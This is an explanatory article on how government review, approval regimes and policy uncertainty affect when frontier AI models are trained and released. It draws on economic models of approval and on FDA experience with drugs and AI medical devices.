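# How regulatory review, committee hearings and political change affect the building and release of new AI systems

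## What stands between building an AI system and releasing it?

Governments affect when new artificial intelligence (AI) systems reach the public, and sometimes whether developers build them at all. They do this by reviewing products, questioning companies and agencies in legislative hearings, and changing policy when new people take office. In medicine, transport and defence, developers have needed official approval for decades before putting many kinds of new product into ordinary use. General-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, are newer, and in most countries developers have released them without needing official approval. Under President Biden, the US government set up a process for testing these models before release, by agreement with developers. An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities.

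The effect of each of these interventions depends a good deal on when it occurs in a system's life.

### From the decision to train to general release

A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time. The developer's first step is deciding to train it, which means choosing a size, a body of data and a budget, and reserving a great deal of computing power. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating such models, put the cost of training the most capable ones at over a hundred million dollars. Outsiders can make training harder by withholding money, chips or electricity, but no US federal statute requires a developer to get anyone's permission to train a model. In December, the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) still described guardrails as a task for the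 next Congress.

Training then takes weeks or months. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of data. In post-training, the developer adjusts its behaviour with further examples and feedback. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note in *An FDA for AI?* that the companies supplying the computing power may be able to notice a run of this size even if the developer reports nothing. However, being able to notice a run does not give them the authority to halt it.

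When building ends, the developer has a prototype, a working system that nobody has yet cleared, released or bought for ordinary use. The developer's staff can start using it at once, which is called internal deployment, and they may use it to build a more capable successor. This can happen before anyone outside the company has seen the system.

Many developers then begin a staged release, giving the system to selected users before the public. Anthropic first gave its Claude Mythos model only to a small group of critical-infrastructure companies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Around this point, governments may conduct a pre-release review, which is any official examination before public release, whether or not the government can refuse the release. Under the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*,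 developers of models with advanced cyber capabilities may give federal agencies access for up to 30 days before the date they plan to share the model with other trusted partners. The review therefore comes before staged release, and general release may follow much later. Developers can also ask whether the order will cover a model while it is still in development.

General release opens the model to anyone who signs up, or lets anyone download it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off if an authority orders it to, but once thousands of people have downloaded the model, nobody can recall their copies.

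### The kinds of gate

Under voluntary testing, the developer decides whether to hand the model over and what to do about the results. In the United States, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, called CAISI until autumn 2026) does much of this testing. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes it as a Commerce Department unit with a role in testing frontier systems before deployment. In May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, all five major US developers were giving the centre early access. It had completed more than 40 assessments but still lacked permanent legal standing.

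A developer that declines such a test breaks no law. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, also relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, which would be the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined.

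Voluntary arrangements can become requirements in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers asked whether US officials would use the access period to impose "soft mandates" or to extract concessions. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, already called the American arrangement de facto licensing, meaning that developers wait for official consent although no statute requires it. An essay in War on the Rocks distinguishes setting up an evaluator from giving somebody the authority to act on its findings. A government can do either without the other, and when it sets up a voluntary testing centre it does only the first.

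Notification is a duty to tell an authority something, such as that a model exists or how it performed on a test. The authority cannot refuse the model, but developers face a penalty if they fail to report. Carpenter and Ezell cite President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report certain test results to the government. The Trump administration has since repealed it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 similarly requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the Act's criterion for "systemic risk", or after the developer knows that it will. The Act ties this criterion to the amount of computation used in training.

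Filing goes further than notification, since the developer submits documents and the authority enters the product in a register. It is just a longer notification if the authority must accept every submission, but it comes close to approval if officials can return the documents and the developer may not serve the public until the product is registered. China's filing system for public generative AI services works more like an approval in practice.

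In a conformity assessment, the manufacturer or an accredited outside firm checks a product against standards that an authority or a standards body has already set. The type of product determines which of them does the check. The checker has little discretion, because a product that meets the standards passes. Under the AI Act, systems for listed high-risk uses will need this assessment before sale once those duties take effect. A supplier that skips it will risk fines and an order to withdraw the product.

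An exemption deals with a different obstacle, an old rule that happens to forbid a new product. A car with no steering wheel, even if it drives well, may break safety standards that regulators wrote for cars with human drivers. The regulator that administers the rule decides whether to waive it, usually with conditions, and the manufacturer can't legally sell the car without a waiver.

Officials can suspend an AI model after its release, much as a drug regulator can take an approved medicine off the market. In the United States, they have used export control law, which the Commerce Department administers and which carries penalties for anyone who ignores an order. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the stated reason was concern over emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the resulting letter to a developer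 "standardless". Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his complaint that the government has enormous power over these models and no coherent framework for when to use it. Without such a framework, a developer cannot know in advance what would satisfy officials.

### Approval regulation

Commentators who want "an FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration, usually mean approval regulation. As Carpenter and Ezell define it, the regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking some later step, such as putting the product on sale, then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. A firm that goes ahead without consent acts illegally, even if its product turns out to be safe.

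An approval system needs both mandatory testing and a regulator that can veto a release. Mandatory testing with no veto is a reporting duty, while a veto is an ordinary barrier to entry if no tests are required. Carpenter and Ezell argue that each power strengthens the other. The regulator has reason to check how firms run their tests because it needs particular results to make its decision, and firms have reason to follow its methods because it can block their release.

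Under the definition, the gate does not have to come at release. *Certified Safe* proposes a scheme modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types, with the first gate before training. A firm planning a training run above a large computing threshold would need a Training Authorization, which would cover the model's details, a timetable, expected capabilities and security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal deployment, and the firm would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the firm would run the experiments, and the regulator would issue a deployment card only if the results satisfied the requirements.

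A bill before the US Congress would require government review closer to release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, which would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release or after substantial modification. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying a model, but could deploy it without doing so if the government missed its deadline. The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which let the FDA require evidence of a new drug's safety before sale, also set a deadline for the regulator. *Certified Safe* recounts that the FDA had only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug. Allowing release when a regulator misses its deadline shifts the burden of official delay from the developer to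 the public.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that most of the burden of approval comes from the experiments the regulator requires, before it reviews the application. A regulator probably sets a higher bar than the firm would set for itself, so the firm has to keep testing after it would have stopped, using the regulator's methods. A new drug goes through animal studies, then Phase I trials for basic toxicity in people without the disease, then Phase II and III trials for safety and efficacy in patients. The agency reads the dossier only after these are finished. If they are right, halving the agency's reading time would leave most of the burden in place. Their argument is based on drug regulation and economic models of it, and the proportions may differ for AI models, where a test can take days.

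Companies seem less likely to meet requirements that fall due after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had committed to 85 follow-up studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments.

### Who can stop what

The table covers powers over frontier models as of December 2026 and leaves out general laws, such as those on fraud, privacy or product liability. The Chinese entries are based on the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) enforces.

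| | Training and internal deployment | Public release | After release | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal veto | No federal veto; developers may offer access for review | Commerce Department can restrict foreign access | Review: executive order, voluntary. Suspension: export control law |
| European Union | No veto; duty to notify the Commission of the largest models | No prior approval for general-purpose models | Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines | AI Act |
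| United Kingdom | No veto | No veto; AI Security Institute tests by agreement | No power specific to frontier models | None |
| China | No veto under the 2023 measures if the public has no access | CAC, through security assessment and filing | CAC can order suspension of a service | Interim Measures |

In the United States, section 3(c) of the White House order bars reading the order's section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing of development or release. Section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. An official who wants to stop a model therefore has to find the authority elsewhere, which is how export control became relevant.

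### Why a gate at release can miss the work behind it

By the time a developer asks for permission to release a model, it has already paid for the training and may have been using the model internally for months. If permission is refused, the developer loses customers and revenue but can keep the model. Unless the refusal also covers internal deployment, its engineers can go on using the model to build the successor, so the company's internal models can keep improving while the public sees a delay.

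AI laws often apply to releasing a system rather than building it. The AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and China's 2023 measures do not cover organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

Drug regulators can leave approval until the end of development because a failed drug does little harm on a shelf. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that an unreleased AI model is as harmless, since someone could steal it or build a similar one. They ask whether approval should also cover large training runs, some kinds of later modification, or the operation of data centres. *Certified Safe* supports requiring approval at early stages, but it lists unsanctioned internal deployment among the main enforcement problems. An inspector would find a company's private use of its own model much harder to detect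 than a product launch.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed restrictions at these earlier points on 30 November 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he wants mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally. He also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors. This wait would slow development even if the public release went ahead on time.

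### Four things called delay

Complaints about delay, and defences of it, often mix up four different things.

One part of the delay is the time a developer spends preparing evidence. Only the extra work counts, meaning tests that the developer would not otherwise have run or would have run faster. Estimates of this part are uncertain because outsiders don't know what the developer would have done if left alone. That uncertainty matters because Carpenter and Ezell expect this part to be the largest.

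Time under review is much easier to measure, because a submission and a decision both have dates. The American order allows up to 30 days of access. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more. These figures are upper limits on how long a review delays a release. If the developer spends the same month on its own safety tests or on fitting out servers, the review may not delay the release at all.

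Developers can also lose time waiting for a rule to be written or published. The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalised it in August without releasing it. Conner found it still unpublished on 13 October, and his open questions included which models it covered. The order also provides for a classified process to set the threshold for coverage, so a company may be unable to tell whether its next model is covered unless the government shares the threshold with it.

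The last is the project that never starts. A developer weighs the likely cost of providing evidence, the likely wait and the chance of refusal, and puts its money elsewhere. That decision leaves no application or date to study, so researchers can only infer it by comparing firms, fields or countries that faced different rules. It is also the hardest of the four to judge, because the missing product might have been useful or dangerous.

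A model can be late without any of these being the cause. Amodei said in November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). By his account, the company chose this delay in development itself, without a regulator requiring it.

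## Why might a required review delay or discourage the next model?

A developer that expects a required review may change its plans long before the review begins. It can run more tests than it otherwise would, apply later, or drop the project. Political scientists and economists have worked out when a firm does each of these, using mathematical models with drug approval as their main example.

### How long to test, and when to give up

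Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, starts with a regulator that doesn't know how dangerous a product is and has to estimate this from tests. The evidence builds up as

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

Here t is the time spent testing, X(t) is the total harm the tests have shown by then, and μ is the product's unknown true rate of harm. The random noise z(t) averages zero but tends to drift further from zero over time, and σ sets its size. A short trial gives a fairly good estimate of μ if σ is small, but a dangerous product can look safe for a long time if σ is large.

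The regulator begins with a guess about μ and updates it as results come in. Its estimate, M(t), is a weighted average of the guess and the evidence, with more weight on the evidence as testing continues. It approves the product at the first moment when

M(t) ≤ B(t)

where B(t) is the highest estimated danger that it will accept at time t. In the long run B(t) rises to rA. A is the regulator's gain from approving, and r is the rate at which it discounts the future, which turns that gain into a yearly amount comparable with a yearly rate of harm. Before then B(t) is lower, so the regulator keeps waiting even when the product already looks worth approving. It does this because it can always approve later, while it can't take back an approval without damaging its reputation.

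Very quick approvals are therefore rare in this theory, even for good products, and some products are never approved although the regulator never formally refuses them. Politics affects the review through A, which depends on the size of the market, the number of citizens pressing for the product and the number of alternatives already on sale. A larger A shortens the expected review. Political pressure can therefore speed up or slow down a decision without any change in the law or the test results.

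Carpenter's basic version leaves the firm with nothing to do but wait. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, let it choose at each stage between applying, running another experiment and withdrawing. The firm starts out knowing more about its product than the regulator does, and both of them see the experiments. The regulator's standard is higher than the firm's. In simplified notation, a firm with a weaker product and one failed experiment behind it withdraws when

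p(x − a) ≤ c

where p is the chance that the next experiment succeeds, x is the value of approval after a success, a is the cost of applying and c is the cost of the experiment. Suppose that approval is worth 100, applying costs 20 and the experiment costs 30. If p is 0.3, the expected gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24, and the firm gives up. If p is 0.4, the gain is 32, and it carries on.

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, combine the two decisions in one rule. Let q be the probability, given all the evidence so far, that the product is good. There is an upper threshold S and a lower threshold s:

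- if q reaches S, the regulator approves the product;
- if q falls to s, the firm abandons it;
- while q lies between them, the firm keeps testing.

The firm chooses s by weighing the prize against the bill. Its expected payoff is

u(q) = Ψ(q)v − [1 − ψ(q) − Ψ(q)] c/r

where v is the value of approval to the firm and c is now the cost of testing per unit of time. Ψ(q) is the chance that the evidence reaches S before s, marked down for the time this takes, and ψ(q) is the same for reaching s first. The first term is the expected prize. In the second, c/r is the cost of testing forever, and the bracket takes off the part that the firm saves by stopping. At the best s, a little more persistence would add as much to the bill as to the expected prize.

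If the regulator raises S, the threshold for approval, approval becomes harder to reach, so the firm raises s, the threshold at which it abandons testing, and gives up sooner. A stricter regulator therefore gets more evidence about products that test well and less about those with poor early results, some of which are good.

The regulator in this model doesn't pay for the tests, so it tends to ask for too many. When it can keep sending the firm back for more, it sets a higher S than it would if it could commit to a standard at the start. Henry and Ottaviani show that committing to the lower standard helps both sides, because the firm then tests unpromising products for longer before giving up. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, finds that the best threshold falls as testing goes on, which keeps a discouraged firm from quitting. A regulator gets these benefits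 only if firms know the standard and believe that it will hold. Developers could not have that assurance about the US framework for testing AI models, which was still unpublished in mid-October.

Whether the regulator should have a veto depends on how expensive testing is and how much harm delay does. If tests are free and delay is harmless, a regulator that commits to a standard makes no mistakes, while firms that choose when to stop testing get too many bad products accepted. Henry and Ottaviani find that once testing is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, society does better by letting the firm choose when to stop, because firms then abandon fewer good products. Testing a frontier model may be cheap compared with training it, but the loss from delaying its release may not be small.

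These theories mostly concern a product already under development. To apply them to the next model, we must also assume that the developer starts the project only if the expected payoff u, at the initial value of q, exceeds the cost of building it. A review that lowers u slightly stops only the projects that were barely worth starting. Stopping the others may take a long or unpredictable review.

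Carpenter and Ezell also point out that drug regulators usually know where to look for harm, such as in the liver, and have established ways of measuring it. They doubt that this is true for frontier AI. If the tests measure the wrong thing, more testing will make the regulator more confident without making its estimate of the danger more accurate.

### Firms that will be back

A firm that expects to apply for approval again has a reason to behave well now. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies earn more from their newest products than from older ones, partly because of patents, so even a profitable company depends on future approvals. Good standing with the regulator can make those approvals more likely and shorten the wait.

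Suppose a developer could save seven days by hiding an awkward test result. If the regulator found out and then spent five extra days on each of the developer's next four models, the developer would lose 20 days. Hiding the result would save time on average only if the chance of being caught were below 7/20, or 35%. If the developer had only one more model to come, hiding the result would save time even if the regulator found out, because the developer would lose only five days. The incentive to disclose the result also weakens if the company is running out of money, or if it expects the next administration to abolish the review.

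Frequent applicants also have the advantage of being familiar to the regulator. In Carpenter's theory, the regulator learns about a firm from each product the firm submits, and on average it approves products faster when it is less uncertain about the firm. A frequent applicant can therefore get faster approval than a newcomer even if its safety record is somewhat worse. This can happen without lobbying or favouritism, so faster approval for big companies doesn't prove that they have captured the regulator.

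Newcomers can expect longer reviews and are less able to afford them. A delay that a large company can absorb may leave a start-up without the cash it needs to survive. Carpenter and Ting add that when testing is short, the regulator's wrongful rejections should fall mostly on smaller firms, for which experiments cost more, though the pattern reverses when testing is long. The same review could therefore discourage a start-up's first frontier model but have little effect on an established developer's next one.

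### What 30 days cost a leading developer

A month is a small part of a drug development project that takes years, but frontier AI moves faster. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the median time a model spends at the top of its capability index at about 49 days.

If one developer has to wait 30 days for a review and its rivals do not, a model that would have led for 49 days, the median, leads for only 19, because the rival's overtaking model still comes out on the same day. The developer loses about 61% of its lead. The American AI Security Act would allow reviews of up to 60 days, which is longer than the median lead.

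If every developer waits the same 30 days, the first model comes out on day 30 and its rival on day 79, so the first developer keeps its 49-day lead. Its revenue arrives a month later, which lowers the value of that revenue by about 0.8% at a discount rate of 10% a year. The public also gets each model a month late, which can be a loss or a protection depending on the model.

The loss also shrinks if the review overlaps with the developer's own preparation. If the developer would have spent 20 of the 30 days preparing anyway, the review adds only 10 days, or about 20% of the lead. In general, the share of the lead that a developer loses is

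(its own added delay − its rival's added delay) / length of the lead

as long as the result lies between zero and one.

A voluntary review can put the developers that cooperate at a disadvantage. Each of them might accept a 30-day wait that applied to everyone, but a developer that submits its model while a rival declines can lose most of its lead. Foreign competitors outside the scheme create the same problem. A compulsory review that covered all close rivals could set each of them back less than a voluntary one of the same length that covered half of them.

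The 61% figure is a rough guide to commercial harm. Half of all leads are shorter than the median, and a 30-day wait would erase a three-week lead. But not all customers switch products whenever a new model tops an index. The calculation also covers only public release. Developers can continue internal work on the successor, though lower sales may leave less money for it.

### Building before the law is settled

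A developer may also hold back because it doesn't know what the law will be. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1983) and *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) explain why. When a firm can't recover the money it spends and will learn something useful by waiting, the option to invest later has value, and the firm gives up that option by investing now. A project can therefore be profitable on average and still not be worth starting today.

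Take a model that costs 100 to build. It will return 180 under a favourable law, which has a probability of 0.6, and 40 under an unfavourable one. Building now is worth

0.6 × 180 + 0.4 × 40 − 100 = 24

The developer could instead wait until it knows the law, and build only if the law is favourable. Because this profit comes later, the developer multiplies it by a discount factor of 0.9. Waiting is worth

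0.9 × 0.6 × (180 − 100) = 43.2

So the developer waits, even though building now would make a profit on average. Waiting avoids a 40% chance of losing 60, which saves 24 on average, while delaying the profit loses only 4.8.

Now add a rival that builds at once. By the time the developer knows the law, the rival has a head start, which cuts the favourable return from 180 to 130. Waiting is now worth

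0.9 × 0.6 × (130 − 100) = 16.2

This is less than 24, so the developer builds now and risks a bad law. The developer switches from waiting to building once the rival's head start pushes the favourable return below about 144. Uncertainty about the law therefore deters a lone developer more than one in a race. In a close race, if a government leaves its rules unsettled, developers may build anyway without knowing which safety requirements to build for.

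A big enough legal risk can slow a developer even when it is racing a rival. Suppose the two possible laws were further apart, with returns of 200 and 10. Building now would still be worth 24, but waiting would be worth 54 without a rival. A rival that takes 50 off the favourable return would reduce the value of waiting to 27, which is still more than 24, so the developer would wait. There is some evidence of this kind of effect outside AI. The economist Gans (2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of liability law.

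The example assumes that waiting will settle the question. A developer that expects another election, order and bill may learn little by waiting a year, so it has less reason to wait. The example also treats the building cost as a single payment. A developer that can train a small version first, or rent out its computing power if the law turns out badly, has less to lose by starting.

### The case for going slowly

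The discussion so far has covered only how delay hurts the developer. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask when slower adoption would make society better off. Their model is an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. After a disaster, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back.

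When the new technology suits all sectors equally well, their rule is to adopt it in a sector once

Q_N − Q_O > πλη [Q_O/(r − g_O) + (d − 1)Q_N/(r − g_N)]

The left side is the immediate gain, where Q_N and Q_O are a sector's output with the new and old technologies. The right side is the expected loss from adopting too early. Here π is the probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck with the new technology. Their product is the yearly risk of being stuck. The bracket is the size of the loss, which is the old technology's future output plus the damage from the new one beyond what it produces. The damage is d times the new technology's output. The growth rates of the old and new technologies are g_O and g_N, and r is the discount rate.

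Each year without a disaster lowers π, and the gap between Q_N and Q_O keeps growing, so every sector eventually adopts the new technology, starting with those where the damage would be smallest. In the paper's main example, π starts at 20%, a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors that have switched would be stuck. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years, with only about 3% of sectors switching in the first 20 years under the rule.

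If the new technology grows 1.8 points faster instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the present, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little.

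Private firms would move faster than this because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector could correct that. If the government can't set such taxes, it can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

These results depend on several strong assumptions. The main case assumes that the damage after a disaster is at least as large as everything the new technology produces. If the damage is smaller, adoption should still be gradual, but faster growth speeds it up. Acemoglu and Lensman also accept that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse, and that nobody knows the right values for their parameters. The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, so a regulator can't use them to decide how long to hold back a particular model.

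This theory assumes that the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anybody uses it, so slower adoption reduces its use but doesn't slow its progress. The theory therefore supports restricting where people use AI, but leaves open whether governments should slow the building of new models.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about a technology's harms as time passes, however few sectors have adopted it. The main objection, which Gans (2025) makes in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, is that people may instead learn about harms by using AI in the real world. In that case, waiting teaches them little, and faster adoption generally reveals the harms sooner, so society can start to respond earlier.

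Each side is probably right about some harms. Testers can measure whether a model helps with cyberattacks before it is released, so a delay for testing can produce useful information. The effect of chatbots on schoolchildren is much harder to discover before schools use them. But Acemoglu and Lensman use this example to illustrate irreversibility, since schools might be unable to give up the technology after learning that it harms students. When a harm appears only in use and is hard to undo, neither delay nor quick release looks like a good option.

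Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a middle course in which the regulator either releases a system immediately or tests it on a limited scale first. After a test, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release the system fully or withdraw it. In their analysis, taxes on harm aren't enough on their own, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each of them believes. A staged release could serve as such a test if the early users resemble the later ones and the developer keeps the model on its own servers, so that the model can still be withdrawn.

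## What do medical approvals show about delay and innovation?

Carpenter, Henry, Ottaviani and other theorists of approval explain why a required review might discourage a project, but their models can't show how often it does. Researchers need records of applications, decisions and later problems to measure that, and such records go back decades in medicine. The FDA has also authorised medical devices that use AI since 1995, so it has been approving AI products for longer than most regulators.

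### The routes for an AI device

Most AI devices on the US market are programs that help doctors read medical images. A maker's route to approval depends on how risky the device is and whether a similar one is already on sale.

The least demanding of the three main routes is 510(k), named after a section of US law. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, called a predicate. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) explains that bench testing and perhaps a small clinical study are usually enough. For software that reads scans, a bench test can involve running it on stored scans that experts have already labelled.

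The De Novo route is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. The maker has to show that conditions set by the FDA for the new type of device can keep its risks acceptable. Once the FDA grants the request, rivals can use the device as a predicate in their own 510(k) submissions.

Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, such as those that sustain life. The maker must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. Grennan and Town describe randomised trials of these devices that involve thousands of patients and cost tens of millions of dollars.

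| Route | Main evidence | FDA target | Usual total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Equivalence to a device already on sale | 95% of decisions within 90 FDA days | Roughly five months |
| De Novo | Proof that set conditions can control the risks of a new type | 70% within 150 FDA days | Roughly a year |
| Premarket approval | Clinical proof of safety and effectiveness | 90% within 180 FDA days, or 320 if outside experts advise | Roughly ten months to a year |

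The targets come from the FDA's agreement with device makers for fiscal years 2023 to 2027. They count only "FDA days", which exclude time the agency spends waiting for the maker to answer questions. A 510(k) can therefore meet its 90-day target even if the maker waits five months for a decision. The total times are approximate averages for all devices, and the median for AI devices alone may differ.

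On 5 September 2026, the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs (2026). Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) came through 510(k), 40 (2.5%) through De Novo and 21 (1.3%) through premarket approval. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 entries in July 2025. About 98% of the entries added between the two counts came through 510(k). The FDA cautions that its list is incomplete.

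The number of new devices has grown quickly despite the reviews. *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), by the software company GigHz, reports 331 authorisations in 2025, up from an average of fewer than two a year between 1995 and 2014. Nobody knows how many devices there would have been under lighter or stricter rules. GigHz also found that 502 of the 740 companies on the list had only one device. A company that doesn't plan another has less reason to protect its standing with the agency.

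The growth may partly reflect how little new clinical evidence the main route requires. RAPS (2025), an association of regulatory professionals, summarised a study by Siontis and colleagues of 903 AI devices. According to public records, the makers of almost a quarter of the devices had run no clinical performance study.

### Updating a device after approval

An approval covers the version of the device that the maker submitted. This works well for a hip implant, which stays the same, but makers of AI devices often retrain their software on new data. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. If each decision takes five months, a maker that wants to update its software every three months will have the next version ready before the FDA has decided on the last one.

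A law passed in 2022 lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

Suppose a maker sells software that looks for bleeding on head scans and moves suspicious ones to the top of a radiologist's queue. The maker's plan lets it retrain the software on scans from new machines. It must test each new version on 1,000 scans kept out of training, 300 of which show a bleed. To pass, the version must find at least 90% of the bleeds and correctly identify at least 85% of the other scans as having no bleed.

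After retraining, the software finds 279 of the 300 bleeds (93%) and correctly marks 609 of the other 700 scans (87%) as having no bleed. The maker can release this version as soon as it documents the results and updates the instructions for users. If the software had found only 264 bleeds (88%), the maker could not have released it under the plan, even though the FDA had agreed to retraining.

Now suppose the maker wants the software to declare some scans normal so that no radiologist has to read them. This change falls outside the plan, however well the software does on the test. Until now, a radiologist would eventually read any scan the software missed, but under the new use nobody would. The maker needs a new submission and may have to use De Novo if no similar device exists.

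A plan moves some of the work to the start of the process, since the maker has to design tests for updates it hasn't built yet. In 2025, only 10.2% of new AI clearances included an authorised plan, according to IntuitionLabs (2026).

### Generative devices in late 2026

A change control plan works only if the maker can describe its changes in advance and control when they happen. Both are harder for generative devices, which write text or hold conversations. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists parts that may change after release, including the underlying model, prompts and guardrails. Many makers also build on another company's model. According to National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* (2026), that company may update its model after the device goes on sale. The device maker can't promise to test such an update first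 unless the supplier gives it notice or keeps the old version running.

The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices on 18 August. The paper suggests judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Because no maker can test every possible question, the FDA is considering an assessment inspired by how doctors train. The maker would first test the device's medical knowledge and safety behaviour, then confirm its performance under clinical conditions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says this confirmation could range from a check on past patient data to a prospective study.

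The FDA's paper creates no new requirements. Comments were due by 19 October, and the agency had received hundreds by early November, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). An FDA official told the news outlet STAT that the goal was formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Device makers preparing an application in the meantime have to guess what evidence the agency will want.

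Mondaq reports that in 2026 the FDA gave its Breakthrough designation to at least two generative AI devices, both of which draft reports on chest X-rays. The designation is meant to speed up development and review, but it doesn't permit a maker to sell the device. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes a pilot that goes further by letting some devices reach patients before their makers have proved them safe. The discussion paper also raises the question of whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if makers monitor it more closely afterwards.

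### The fall in new drugs after 1962

Before 1962, US drug makers had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. That year, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in several countries, Congress also required makers to prove that their drugs worked. In the best-known estimate of the losses caused by medical regulation, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to work out how many drugs this requirement had kept off the market.

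Peltzman fitted a statistical model of the number of new drugs each year to the period before 1962 and used it to predict the years that followed. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an account critical of the agency, reports that the model predicted about 41 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient that nobody has sold before) a year. The actual average was 16 a year between 1963 and 1970, down from 42 between 1951 and 1962.

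Peltzman estimated that patients lost far more from missing effective drugs than they saved by avoiding ineffective ones, with a net loss equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, adds that by his estimates the cost of developing a drug doubled, while the incidence of ineffective drugs did not fall.

The study's main weakness is that it compares one country before and after a law, while much else was changing. Thalidomide would probably have made companies and doctors more cautious even without new legislation. Drug research also became less productive in Britain during the 1960s, though the fall was smaller than in the United States. New combinations of existing ingredients had already fallen before the law, from 352 a year in 1955–1958 to 239 in 1959–1962. But new chemical entities had not declined before 1962, which makes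 it harder to dismiss the law as a cause of their later fall.

The drugs that disappeared were also probably not all minor. New chemical entities introduced in the previous five years made up 20% of US prescription drug sales in 1961, but 5.5% in 1971. The law may well have reduced innovation substantially, though probably by less than the full gap between 41 and 16. The count also doesn't distinguish drugs that companies stopped developing from drugs that were still in testing or under review.

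The harm from delay also depends on what patients are waiting for. A month's delay to a vaccine during a pandemic can do far more harm than the same delay to the fifth drug for an ordinary condition. In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan finds that faster approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

### The first device of its kind

The firm that opens a new market may face a longer review than those that follow. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) examined three decades of approval times for high-risk medical devices in the United States. The first device in a new category spent 34% longer in the approval process than the second, a difference of 7.2 months. This implies roughly 28 months for the first device and 21 for the second.

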